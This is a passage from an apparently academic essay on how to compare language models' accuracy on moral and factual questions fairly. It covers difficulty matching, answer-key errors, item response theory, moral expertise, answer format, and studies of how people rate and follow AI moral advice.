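Mathematicians can find such errors by reworking the problem. Someone who doubts a label in ETHICS can collect more opinions or argue about the case, but has no comparable way to settle it. An investigator will therefore usually know *e* much better for the factual set. For the moral set, a range such as 76% to 96% reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected figure.

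## Matching the two sets for expertise and difficulty

Even with two flawless answer keys, a comparison is unfair if one set of questions is harder than the other. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of questions that any adult can answer and 80% of those that require a specialist, whether the questions are moral or factual. The choice of questions alone can then make the model look better or worse on morality. It will score 18 percentage points higher on morality if an investigator compares specialist facts, such as how two drugs interact, with everyday moral questions, such as whether a nurse may steal from a patient. It will score 18 points lower on morality if the investigator compares everyday facts with specialist moral dilemmas.

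It is easy to mismatch difficulty when using ready-made benchmarks. Most adults can answer the short commonsense items in ETHICS, such as whether it is wrong to feed a dog expired meat, but very few can solve a FrontierMath problem. The difference between a system's scores on the two would mainly reflect how much harder the mathematics is.

### What any adult should know

Groll and Decker objected that the philosophers' examples contrast moral claims everyone should know with factual claims few people could know. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci, 2019) explains their reasoning. In one of their cases, Micah believes that burning cats for fun is wrong, but only because Eleanor told him so. This is disturbing, but Groll and Decker blame Micah's ignorance rather than his reliance on Eleanor. They think people need certain "normal knowledge" to get about in the world, and that others expect any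 well-functioning person to have it. It includes basic moral truths, as well as simple logic and what people can see for themselves. A man who had to ask whether there was a cup on the table in front of him would seem as odd as Micah. Nobody minds taking a mathematician's word for a complicated equation, and Groll and Decker think it is equally fine to take someone's word on how to weigh moral reasons when the answer isn't obvious.

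Covaci accepts this diagnosis of Micah but denies that it covers every troubling case. She imagines someone who is neither ignorant nor otherwise morally flawed but who repeatedly defers on moral questions, sometimes because his judgement is clouded and sometimes because he is unsure. She finds this habit problematic even if no single instance is. Her objection concerns what deferring does to a person, so an investigator can accept it and still use Groll and Decker's work as a basis for comparing moral questions that everyone should be able to answer with factual questions that everyone should be able to answer, and specialist moral questions with specialist factual ones.

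| | Factual question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Any adult should know | Can people catch flu from someone who has it? | Is it wrong for a nurse to steal a patient's painkillers? |
| Calls for a specialist | Does grapefruit juice raise the level of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in the blood? | A patient can no longer make decisions. A year ago, when she could, she refused this treatment in writing. Is it permissible to give it to her now that she seems to want it? |

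Only comparisons within a row follow the rule. But people often don't know what they should, so the investigator needs to find out how many people can actually answer each question.

### Testing lay people and specialists on both sets

Evaluators can match the two sets by giving the same questions to a reference group of people and using their results as the basis for comparison. Matching is easier within one field that has both kinds of question. Clinical medicine is a good choice because doctors and nurses face both in their daily work and the two sets can share a vocabulary.

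The investigator has lay people and specialists answer both sets under the same conditions, without looking anything up. The specialists should include doctors and clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on hard cases. If the ethicists also beat the lay people on questions about drug interactions, some of their advantage on the moral questions may come from general education or from being good at tests.

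The specialists who take the test can't be the ones who wrote the answer key, because they would score well just by agreeing with themselves. If the key consists of the panel's majority answers, the investigator can score each member against a key built from the other members' answers.

Some apparent moral expertise is factual knowledge. A doctor knows what the professional code says about confidentiality, and a lay person may not. If the answer key follows the code, a question about whether a doctor may tell a patient's brother about a hereditary disease partly tests knowledge of the code. Question writers can avoid this by stating the rule and asking whether it would be wrong to follow it in this case.

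Every item now has two percentages, the share of lay people and the share of specialists who answered it correctly. The investigator can use both to pair factual items with moral ones. For example, a factual item that 55% of lay people and 85% of specialists get right could go with any moral item that comes within five points of each figure. The investigator then drops items that have no match. If that would remove too many, the investigator can instead keep them all and reweight them by difficulty in the final analysis.

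Matching the sets requires both the percentage of lay people and the percentage of specialists who answer each item correctly. Two items that 55% of lay people get right may differ greatly if specialists score 95% on one and 60% on the other. The first calls for knowledge that specialists have, while the second may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

Small reference groups make the pairing unreliable. If 100 lay people answer an item and about half are right, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 5 points. With 20 specialists and a true score of 85%, it is 8 points, so matching single items to within 5 points would mostly reflect sampling error. An investigator with a small panel will do better matching groups of items. Selection also introduces a bias. If moral questions are mostly easy for lay people, the few that look hard will include some on which this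 group scored low by chance, and a second group would score higher on those. The investigator should therefore test the chosen items on new people before calling the sets matched.

The matched items may also be unrepresentative. If specialists rarely do much better than lay people on moral questions, a moral set with a large specialist advantage will consist of unusual questions, and the result will apply only to questions like them.

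### Putting the items on a scale

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that came out of educational testing, offers a more refined way to describe the items. It starts from a record of who got which item right and estimates the ability of each test-taker together with two numbers for each item. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how steeply the chance rises with ability around that level. If θ is the test-taker's ability, *d* the item's difficulty and *k* its discrimination, then

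probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *d*))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50% whatever the value of *k*. If *k* is 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance, and a test-taker one unit below has a 12% chance. If *k* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item does little to distinguish the two. Versions of the formula for multiple-choice tests add a third number to account for lucky guesses.

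Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Disputes* records whether each of 144 language models correctly answered each of 346 multiple-choice questions in applied ethics from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The models date from around 2023, and the best of them scored 80%, so the results don't measure how current systems perform. Among the sample questions shown, the share of models that answered correctly ranges from 3% to 83%. The few models that answered the hardest of these correctly include two small ones, one of them built for writing stories.

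MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If only 3% of models choose the keyed answer, then either nearly all of them fell for the same wrong option or the key is wrong. Item response theory helps to find such items, because an item's estimated discrimination is negative when weak test-takers do better on it than strong ones. A negative estimate is a good reason to recheck the key for a factual item, but a weaker reason for a moral one, since the abler models may have learned the same mistaken opinion from similar text.

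An investigator can't use the data alone to put moral and factual items on one scale and pick those of equal difficulty. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding one unit to everyone's moral ability and one unit to the difficulty of every moral item leaves every predicted percentage unchanged. If lay people get 70% of the moral items right, the items may be easy or lay people may be good at moral judgement, and collecting more answers won't show which. This doesn't matter within a single domain, because all the items shift together, but an investigator comparing two domains needs to know the size of the shift.

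Even when the same people take both tests, the investigator has to make an assumption to match the tests for difficulty, because those people may be better at one than the other. A useful assumption is that this reference group is, on average, equally able in both domains, so that "difficult" means difficult for that group. Assuming instead that a single ability lies behind both kinds of answer would make the comparison pointless, because a system then couldn't be better at facts than at morals.

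Pairing items by the percentage of people who get them right relies on the same unstated assumption. A moral item and a factual item that 60% of lay people get right are equally hard only if lay people are as good at moral questions as at factual ones. If people, including specialists, are poor moral judges, the moral items will be easier than the factual items they are paired with, and the matching will hide some of a model's moral unreliability. The gap between the matched sets therefore compares the model's performance with people's, and can't show that the model is equally good at finding moral and factual truth.

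Items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. A drug interaction that few lay people have heard of may appear in thousands of documents in the model's training data. The investigator can check whether the model's errors fall mostly on the items that people find hard. If they don't, human difficulty is a poor guide to difficulty for the model, and matching on it will do less to make the comparison fair.

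### What the same scores say about three different questions

Consider an invented set of results for a model that took two unmatched clinical tests.

| | Factual items | Moral items |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 40% | 70% |
| Experts | 90% | 80% |
| Model | 88% | 78% |
| Model's shortfall from experts | 2 points | 2 points |
| Model's position between lay people (0) and experts (1) | 0.96 | 0.80 |

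The raw gap is 88 − 78 = 10 points. A user whose questions resemble those in the test should expect 12 errors in 100 factual answers and 22 in 100 moral ones.

The shortfall measures how many correct answers a hospital would lose by consulting the model instead of an expert. The loss is 2 per 100 questions, whether the questions are moral or factual. Relative to the best available human alternative, the model is therefore equally reliable in the two domains.

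The position is the fraction of the gap between lay people and experts that the model has closed. It is (88 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.96 for the factual items and (78 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.80 for the moral ones. This measure compares how much of the available expertise the model has acquired in each domain, and the model does worse on morality.

A fourth figure, the model's errors relative to an expert's, makes the model look more reliable on moral questions than on factual ones. The model makes 12 factual errors for every 10 an expert makes, which is 20% more, and 22 moral errors for every 20, which is only 10% more. Anyone who reports just one of these figures can make the model look less reliable on moral questions, equally reliable, or more reliable.

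The position is also the least stable of them, because experts and lay people are only 10 points apart on the moral items. If each set has 200 items, the standard error of the model's moral score is about 2.9 points, which shifts its position by 0.29. On the factual items, the shift is only 0.05. The difference between 0.96 and 0.80 could easily be due to chance, even if the lay and expert scores were exact. Reducing the standard error of the moral position to 0.05 would take nearly 6,900 moral items.

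However, the position can stay the same even when errors in the key distort the raw gap. Suppose that each item has four options, that 10% of the moral key is wrong while the factual key is sound, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options, so that a wrong answer matches a wrong key one time in three. Correcting for these errors raises the moral scores to about 77% for lay people, 88.5% for experts and 86% for the model. The raw gap falls from 10 points to about 2, but the model's position is still 0.80, because the correction multiplies all the differences between the scores by the same factor.

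This works only if experts are no more likely than lay people to share the answer key's mistakes. Experts whose colleagues wrote the key probably share more of its mistakes, which makes their score too high and the model look further behind them than it is.

### Who counts as a moral expert

All the figures except the raw gap depend on the experts' scores, and it is unclear whose scores to use for moral questions. A hospital can check a radiologist's diagnoses against biopsies and learn over the years which radiologists to trust. There is no similar check on whether an ethicist was right that a patient's written refusal still binds her doctors. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen lists explanations for the unease about moral deference, including the view that everyone is roughly on a par in moral judgment. If that view is true, a test with a correct answer key should find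 almost no difference between lay people and ethicists, and the model's position between them would be meaningless.

Without an independent check, an expert score of 80% may only mean that ethicists agree with other ethicists 80% of the time. If a panel of utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, wrote the answer key, utilitarians would score as experts and many theologians would not.

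Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, defends deference to experts in a much less demanding sense. An expert only has to judge a certain class of moral questions more reliably than the person asking, and that person has to know this. Even if every normal adult could in principle work out every moral truth, some would have learned more than others. Everyone accepts that children should defer to their elders. Anyone who denies that any such difference lasts into adult life has to hold that moral learning stops early in adulthood or that coming of age removes the gap.

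In Sreenivasan's example, a poor cousin from the country is coming to town for a job interview and asks the host for a place to stay. The host's flat is tiny and there is a baby. He can offer the floor, pay for a hotel he can barely afford, or find a friend with a couch, and he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel. He asks Gina, who he knows is a reliable judge of generosity. She says the couch is fine, and he accepts her answer without understanding why. Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with this. If the host can't understand the reasons anyway, refusing Gina's word would only leave him to guess or do nothing.

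This notion of an expert suits a benchmark because it is comparative and limited to a class of questions. The investigator only needs a group that answers questions about consent, for example, more reliably than lay people do. However, Sreenivasan thinks it is easier to be a reliable judge of a single virtue, such as generosity, than of what is right all things considered, which also involves the other virtues and the conflicts between them. He expects reliable overall judges to be very scarce. Benchmark questions about whether an act is wrong usually require this kind of overall verdict.

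Sreenivasan's example also assumes that the host knows Gina is reliable. An investigator would have to establish that the panel is reliable, and checking this directly would require the correct answer key, which the panel was supposed to supply.

An investigator can gather some evidence of expertise without an answer key. She can put undisputed questions among the hard ones and exclude specialists who get them wrong, although passing doesn't show that anyone is reliable on the hard ones. She can also measure whether specialists contradict themselves less than lay people when a case is repeated in different words or the cases are reordered. If they contradict themselves just as often, their claim to be better judges is weak. Finally, she can measure whether specialists agree with one another more than lay people do. Agreement is harder to interpret, because people who studied the same textbooks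 may make the same mistakes.

Even good specialists may overlook relevant points, as the philosophers in Zhu and Lazar's study did. The experts' score therefore has its own errors, and a system could deserve a higher score.

### Why high ratings do not show accuracy

Several studies have avoided the problem of the key by asking people whose moral advice they prefer. The best known is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* summarises its two experiments. In the first, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those written by ordinary people. The second compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice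 column in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred participants rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but found no significant difference in nuance.

The paper's title refers to perceived expertise, which is what the ratings measure. The Decoder's headline changes this to better moral reasoning, as does the preprint's statement, quoted in Scientific American, that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

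The ratings can't support that conclusion, because lay raters can recognise correct advice only as far as their own moral judgement is correct. In the invented example, lay people got 30% of the moral items wrong. On a question that most of them get wrong, they would tend to prefer a model that repeats their mistake to an ethicist who corrects it. A system could therefore earn high ratings just by telling people what they already think. The comparison also involved a single ethicist, so it is weak evidence about ethicists in general.

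Style also affects ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4's evaluations were rated higher than those by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to GPT-4's wording. If so, the same verdicts would have scored lower in plainer prose.

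Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the predictions of GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions were highly correlated with the human ratings, but they differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral actions higher than people did and bad actions lower. So lay people may prefer GPT-4o's advice to a philosopher's even though the model is a poor guide to their own judgements, and neither result measures how often the model is right.

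Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, improved on the earlier design. They object that GPT-4o's training data covered the period when some of the columns Dillion and colleagues used were published, so the model might have seen Appiah's answers. Their own 20 dilemmas all appeared after the release of the model they tested, GPT-4. To reduce differences in style, they gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also recruited 17 raters with more expertise in ethics (academics and clergy), alongside 69 business students and 100 people from an online panel. All the raters judged the advice without knowing its source.

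Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, so a substantial difference in either direction is unlikely. Other participants saw advice from both and chose the more useful piece. The online panel chose GPT-4's in 59.6% of cases, the business students in 51.3% and the experts in 55.5%.

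The experts' figure is the most relevant one here and also the weakest. Only 11 experts made such choices, and the confidence interval for how often experts prefer GPT-4's advice runs from about a third to three-quarters. The study was too small to find a moderate difference, so the result doesn't show that experts consider GPT-4's advice as good as Appiah's.

In a second experiment with 642 participants, some saw who had written each piece of advice and others did not. Participants favoured the human in 53.2% of choices when they saw the sources and 46.3% when they did not, although the advice was the same.

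Meincke and colleagues asked their experts which advice was useful, but advice can be useful without being right. It might, for instance, set out the considerations clearly and still reach the wrong verdict. To compare GPT-4's accuracy with the experts', someone would have had to collect the experts' own answers to the dilemmas before they read either reply, then score those answers and GPT-4's against a key that neither the experts nor Appiah had written.

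## Matching the form in which answers are asked for and given

The people who compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's read whole paragraphs from each. According to Scientific American, Terwiesch, who ran one of those comparisons, thinks it is hard to separate the appeal of an AI system's moral advice from how the system delivers it. A benchmark such as ETHICS avoids this problem because the system only has to judge whether an act is wrong, but people rarely consult a chatbot for a one-word answer.

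An answer's channel is the form in which it reaches the user. It can be a bare verdict (such as "84 °C" or "wrong"), a verdict with reasons, or a dialogue in which the user can question the answer and the system can ask for missing details. Answers on tests of factual knowledge are often a letter or a number, while readers in tests of moral advice often see an argument. An investigator who combines existing tests can therefore easily end up comparing two channels as well as two subjects.

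### Why a reasoned answer tests the reader too

When a system gives reasons for its answer, a reader can check them. Suppose it says that a father shouldn't read his daughter's messages because she would stop confiding in him. A reader who knows that she stopped years ago can see that this reason fails. If the system had only answered "wrong", the reader would have had nothing to check. So an investigator who measures how often people reach the right answer after reading a reasoned reply is testing the system and the reader together.

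Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *r* the share of its correct answers that readers accept, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that readers replace with the right one. Then

readers' accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Suppose a system is right on 85% of factual questions and 80% of moral ones, and readers accept 95% of its correct answers. They correct 10% of its errors when they see a bare verdict and 40% when they see reasons. With bare verdicts, readers are then right on 82.25% of factual questions and 78% of moral ones. With reasons, they are right on 86.75% and 84%.

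| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 82% | 78% |
| Verdict with reasons | 87% | 84% |

The system is less accurate on moral questions than on factual ones, and readers also do worse on moral questions, whether the answers are bare or reasoned. But comparing bare factual answers (82%) with reasoned moral ones (84%) makes the moral answers look better.

The example assumes that reasons help readers equally in both subjects, which may be false. A system might explain that water boils about 1 °C lower for every 300 metres of altitude, so it boils at about 84 °C on a summit of 4,800 metres. Most readers can check the arithmetic but have to take the rate on trust. They can often assess a moral reason without looking anything up, but if it rests on a mistaken assumption they share, they won't notice the mistake.

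### Crossing subject with channel

To find out, an investigator can put both sets of questions through all three channels and assign readers to them at random.

| Channel | Factual question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | How often the system is right, and how readily people take a fact on its word | How often the system is right, and how readily people defer to it on a moral question |
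| Verdict with reasons | Whether readers also notice bad evidence or a faulty calculation | Whether readers also notice a false premise or a poor principle |
| Dialogue | Whether user and system together find the missing facts | Whether user and system together find the missing considerations |

Each cell needs two scores, one for the system's answer and one for the reader's final answer. The investigator also needs a group that answers without seeing the system's answer, because readers may already know the answer.

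Asking for reasons can change the verdict as well as the reader's response to it, since language models often answer differently when they work through a problem in writing. The investigator can separate the two effects by generating one full reply to each question, then showing some readers the whole reply and others only the verdict. Both groups see the same verdict, so any difference between them comes from how readers respond to the reasons. Running the questions again with one-word answers shows how much writing out reasons changes the system's accuracy. Many current models reason before they reply even when the user sees only one word, so the investigator should use the same reasoning setting for moral and factual questions.

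The share of errors that readers correct is hard to estimate for a good system, because a system that gets 85 of 100 questions right makes only 15 errors. The investigator can add wrong answers with plausible reasons, provided that participants learn the truth afterwards.

Dialogue is the hardest channel to match because users ask different things. Limiting the number of messages helps. The moral and factual sets should also contain the same proportion of questions that nobody can answer without more information. For example, whether a father may read his daughter's messages might depend on whether anyone has threatened her, and the temperature at which water boils "on the summit" depends on which summit it is. Evaluations of moral competence seldom test whether a model can tell when it needs more information. Only three of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed did so, probably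 because most set-ups allow a single reply to a fixed scenario.

### How the question format can create a gap

A difference in format can distort the comparison even when nobody reads the answers. Each question in Moral Scenarios, one part of the MMLU exam, describes two acts and asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. One pair is wearing a fake moustache to a costume party and watering a neighbour's lawn for pay. The model must choose one of four letters, which stand for "wrong, wrong", "wrong, not wrong" and so on. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios* lists 895 such questions. The benchmark includes only scenarios on which at least four out of five people agreed, so they should be easy, but open models did worse on this part than on nearly any other.

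In 2023 Morris split each question in two, so that models judged one act at a time, and reported that accuracy was 37% better. This could mean 37 percentage points or 37% of the original score. A model that judges 73% of single acts correctly, with independent errors, will get both acts in a pair right only 53% of the time (0.73²). Going from 53% to 73% is a 37% relative improvement, so arithmetic alone could account for a relative gain of that size. Arithmetic could not account for a gain of 37 points, because with independent errors the gap between *p* and *p*² is never more than 25 points. Even a model that guesses gains 25 points from the change, since it scores 25% on four options and 50% on two.

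Arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain the drop in performance on pairs. Morris also kept the acts in pairs but let two models answer in short statements instead of choosing a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well in this format as it had on single acts, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, regained 63% of the performance it had lost. If a model still had to judge both acts correctly to score, this suggests much of the difficulty lay in translating two judgements into one letter.

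The format also changed which model scored higher. Among models with 13 billion parameters, Stable-Platypus2 scored highest on the paired questions, while Firefly-ziya-13B scored below chance on those but slightly higher than Stable-Platypus2 on single acts. The official score would have misled anyone choosing between the two for moral advice.

These findings are about old models. In a later comment, Morris reported that the gap was still large in Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but had mostly closed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A moderate gap reappeared when Morris switched off that model's reasoning. Newer models may have no trouble with the format, but an investigator can't assume this for a small model or one that has to answer immediately.

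The remedy is to use the same format for moral and factual questions. A factual counterpart to Moral Scenarios would present two statements, such as "Water boils at 84 °C at sea level" and "Grapefruit juice raises simvastatin levels", and offer the same four lettered options for "true, true", "true, false" and so on. If pairing the items lowered accuracy equally on both sets, the moral content would not explain the drop.

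Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, used the same format for moral and non-moral choices. They ran four models 15 times each in April 2025. In one moral conflict, the head of a company can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution. Routine choices, such as one between higher pay and a shorter commute, involve no moral value. After every choice, the models answered the same five questions about how difficult it had been. They rated the moral conflicts at 4.69 on average and the routine choices at 4.93, which is not a significant difference. People in earlier studies found the moral conflicts harder. The response format can't explain the models' result, since it was identical throughout. But a choice between pay and commuting time has no correct answer, so the experiment compares ratings of difficulty, not accuracy.

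### Cases in which the system has to find what matters

The description of a case can make a question easier by picking out the relevant facts. "A nurse steals a patient's painkillers" includes only what matters. A real account of the same ward might mention a missing box of tablets along with the broken lift and the new rota, so the system would have to work out which detail matters.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used 12 short cases, taken from published research, that openly state the morally relevant features. The second used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, which avoid loaded language and mix the relevant features with irrelevant details. Six models and a group of lay people identified the relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and listed further information that would be useful. In each experiment,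 nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers.

The researchers estimated how strongly these judges favoured each model's answers over the lay answers. The table shows their estimates for identifying morally relevant features, converted into the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer, where 50% means no preference.

| Model | Ready-made cases | Cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
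| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than lay people at weighting the features of the new cases. No model differed significantly from lay people in explaining why the features mattered or in drawing a conclusion. This suggests that these models, all now old, had more trouble noticing moral features than reasoning about them.

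The result is less clear than it looks because the two experiments differed in several ways. The published cases might have been in the models' training data, but the new ones could not have been. Different people wrote the lay answers, and most judges lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. GPT-4o also reworded the new cases, which may have made them easier for it. A cleaner test would present each new case twice, once as a short summary of the relevant features and once with the irrelevant detail included.

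The researchers also chose the best of several lay answers for each case but used the first answer from each model, which made the lay answers better than a typical lay person's. This makes the models look worse in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the drop between them. Judges agreed only loosely. On average, about 73% of those who saw a given pair chose the same answer, compared with the 64% expected on the larger side if eight people chose by tossing coins.

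Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the judges did not rate them higher than lay people on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues take this to mean that their lay participants reasoned about as well as philosophers. It could equally mean that lay judges don't recognise when a philosopher's answer is better.

Neither experiment included factual questions, so it is unclear whether the models have trouble with moral features in particular or with any relevant detail in a long text. A comparable factual task would be to find the evidence that answers a question nobody has raised. For example, a doctor reading a patient's notes has to notice that the patient takes simvastatin and drinks grapefruit juice every morning, even though the notes mention them pages apart.

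The same text can be used in both tests. The notes on this patient could also record that his daughter has asked the staff to hide his diagnosis from him. The investigator would ask some systems whether the notes reveal a medical problem and others whether they reveal a moral one, so that the length and the amount of irrelevant detail are the same. Short versions would state the juice and the drug, or the daughter's request, in one sentence. Suppose that when the system has to read the full notes, its accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on the medical problems and from 85% to 60% on the moral ones. The drops are 15 and 25 points, and only the 10-point difference between them suggests a specifically moral weakness.

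Even the question "Is there a moral problem here?" hints that there may be one. A stricter test would ask what the ward manager should know about the patient and count how often the reply mentions the drug interaction and the daughter's request.

### Scoring the reasons themselves

Evaluators have begun to score a system's reasons as well as its verdicts. Of the 69 papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 68 elicited verdicts from models, 33 elicited justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues propose testing models on long, unedited streams of information, such as records of an AI agent's actions, without pointing out when something morally important happens. They also propose that evaluators judge whether a model is reasonable, and compare its verdicts with a supposed moral truth only in extreme cases. A reasonable model would avoid clearly unacceptable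 verdicts, justify the ones it gives, treat similar cases alike and make understandable mistakes.

A score for reasonableness is difficult to compare with factual accuracy, because a reasonable answer can still be wrong. For example, a system that slightly misjudges the altitude of Mont Blanc and gives the boiling point of water there as 86 °C has made an understandable mistake, but its answer is incorrect. An investigator who scores moral answers for consistency and sound justification should therefore score factual answers the same way. Factual accuracy then remains a separate figure with no moral counterpart.

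MoReBench shows how much a score for reasons can differ from a score for outcomes. Scale AI says the benchmark scores a model's intermediate reasoning against more than 23,000 criteria. According to Scale Labs, models met over 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those for weighing competing considerations. Investigators could therefore rate the same models as good or poor at moral questions, depending on which criteria they used. The size of the difference is uncertain because Zhu and Lazar found that many of the rubrics didn't follow the benchmark's own rules.

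A good justification may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. None of the papers in the survey tested whether the model based its verdicts on the reasons it gave. A mismatch may hardly matter to a user with a single question, because a sound argument supports its conclusion regardless of who produced it or how, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict the next verdict.

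An investigator can test whether a system relies on the reason it gives by changing the fact it cites. For example, if a system answers that a father may read his daughter's messages because a stranger has threatened her, the investigator removes the threat and asks again. If the system still answers yes, but with a new reason, it was probably not relying on the threat. Similarly, a system that attributes water's low boiling point to altitude should give a higher one when the investigator changes the location to sea level.

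### What people do with moral advice

Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* studied attitudes to moral advice from machines in four experiments with 2,604 participants. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the advice rested on utilitarian principles. What people say about such advice may differ from what they do when they receive it.

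Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked what the seller should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

In the first study, 189 people in Britain read GPT-4o's advice on six dilemmas. Half believed it came from ChatGPT and half believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Selfish advice produced judgements about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

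The second study, with 490 people, varied the quality of the chatbot's earlier advice. Participants judged a dilemma, asked a chatbot for advice on other problems, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its recommendation. For some participants, the researchers had told the chatbot to give useless advice. For example, it suggested that a person whose teammates weren't doing their share should try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated this version far worse, but its recommendation on the dilemma changed their judgments about as much as the good version's did. They may have forgiven the bad chatbot, since both versions gave the same competent recommendation on the dilemma, and ratings of the bad one rose considerably after participants read it.

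In the third study, 663 people judged a dilemma before and after the chatbot recommended the selfish option. The chatbot gave plausible reasons, absurd reasons (for example, that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price), or no reasons. The version without reasons restated the dilemma to keep the length similar. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while the one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, and Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

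That conclusion is too strong. The paper's averages imply that the plausible reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 3 points. Better reasons might also have persuaded more people, because the plausible ones were not very good. They told participants that the uncle would understand and that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at an average of 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

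An experiment by Krügel and colleagues, described by Landes and colleagues, provides some independent support for the conclusion. Krügel and colleagues showed participants a dilemma about sacrificing a life and what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT's advice. The advice was equally persuasive with and without a short justification. But one dilemma and one short justification are a narrow basis for a claim about reasons in general.

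Reasons seem to matter when people choose an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three chatbots for each person. In one example, someone who cares more about friends than achievement has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. One chatbot recommended the party because going shows care for the friend. Another also recommended the party, but because going would improve the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overstretching oneself.

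Over eight dilemmas, participants most often wanted to ask the chatbot that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of the time). They chose the one that matched both their values and the decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may welcome an alternative that takes their values seriously. However, they inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking. Some participants may have cared most about their friends and still wanted to stay at home, in which case the "opposite" decision was their own.

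The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the chatbots would say. Participants could also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only advise them, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks differed from those used for advising and acting, which may partly explain the 27% figure.

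### Reliance is not reliability

None of these experiments measured whether the advice was right. Landes and colleagues measured how much it influenced people, and Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) found that people followed a chatbot's advice on personal matters but that doing so did not improve their well-being, so following advice doesn't show that it helps either. If users accept fewer moral answers than factual ones, an investigator who treats acceptance as a sign of quality will report a moral weakness that the system may not have.

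These experiments also can't show whether people rely on AI systems differently for moral and factual questions, because none of them tested factual ones. Andow's survey did include descriptive claims, but it was about taking a friend's word, and it recorded opinions about trust rather than changes of mind.

A suitable experiment would have people answer both kinds of question, show them advice that the investigator knows to be correct or incorrect, and let them answer again. The most informative participants are those whose first answers disagreed with the advice. Suppose that on factual questions 70% of them switch when the advice is correct and 30% when it is incorrect, while on moral questions the figures are 50% and 45%. They accept correct advice less often on moral questions, and they are also much worse at telling it from incorrect advice, since the gap between the two rates is 5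 points instead of 40. Making the system's moral answers more accurate would help these users, but it would not help them recognise its remaining errors.

The third study by Landes and colleagues could include a factual question with only a small change. Besides judging the laptop case, participants could judge which of two cities has more inhabitants, using the same scale and seeing the same three kinds of support for the chatbot's recommendation. If a bare recommendation shifted people's judgments as much as a reasoned one on the city question too, their deference would have little to do with morality.

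## Matching the cost of a wrong answer

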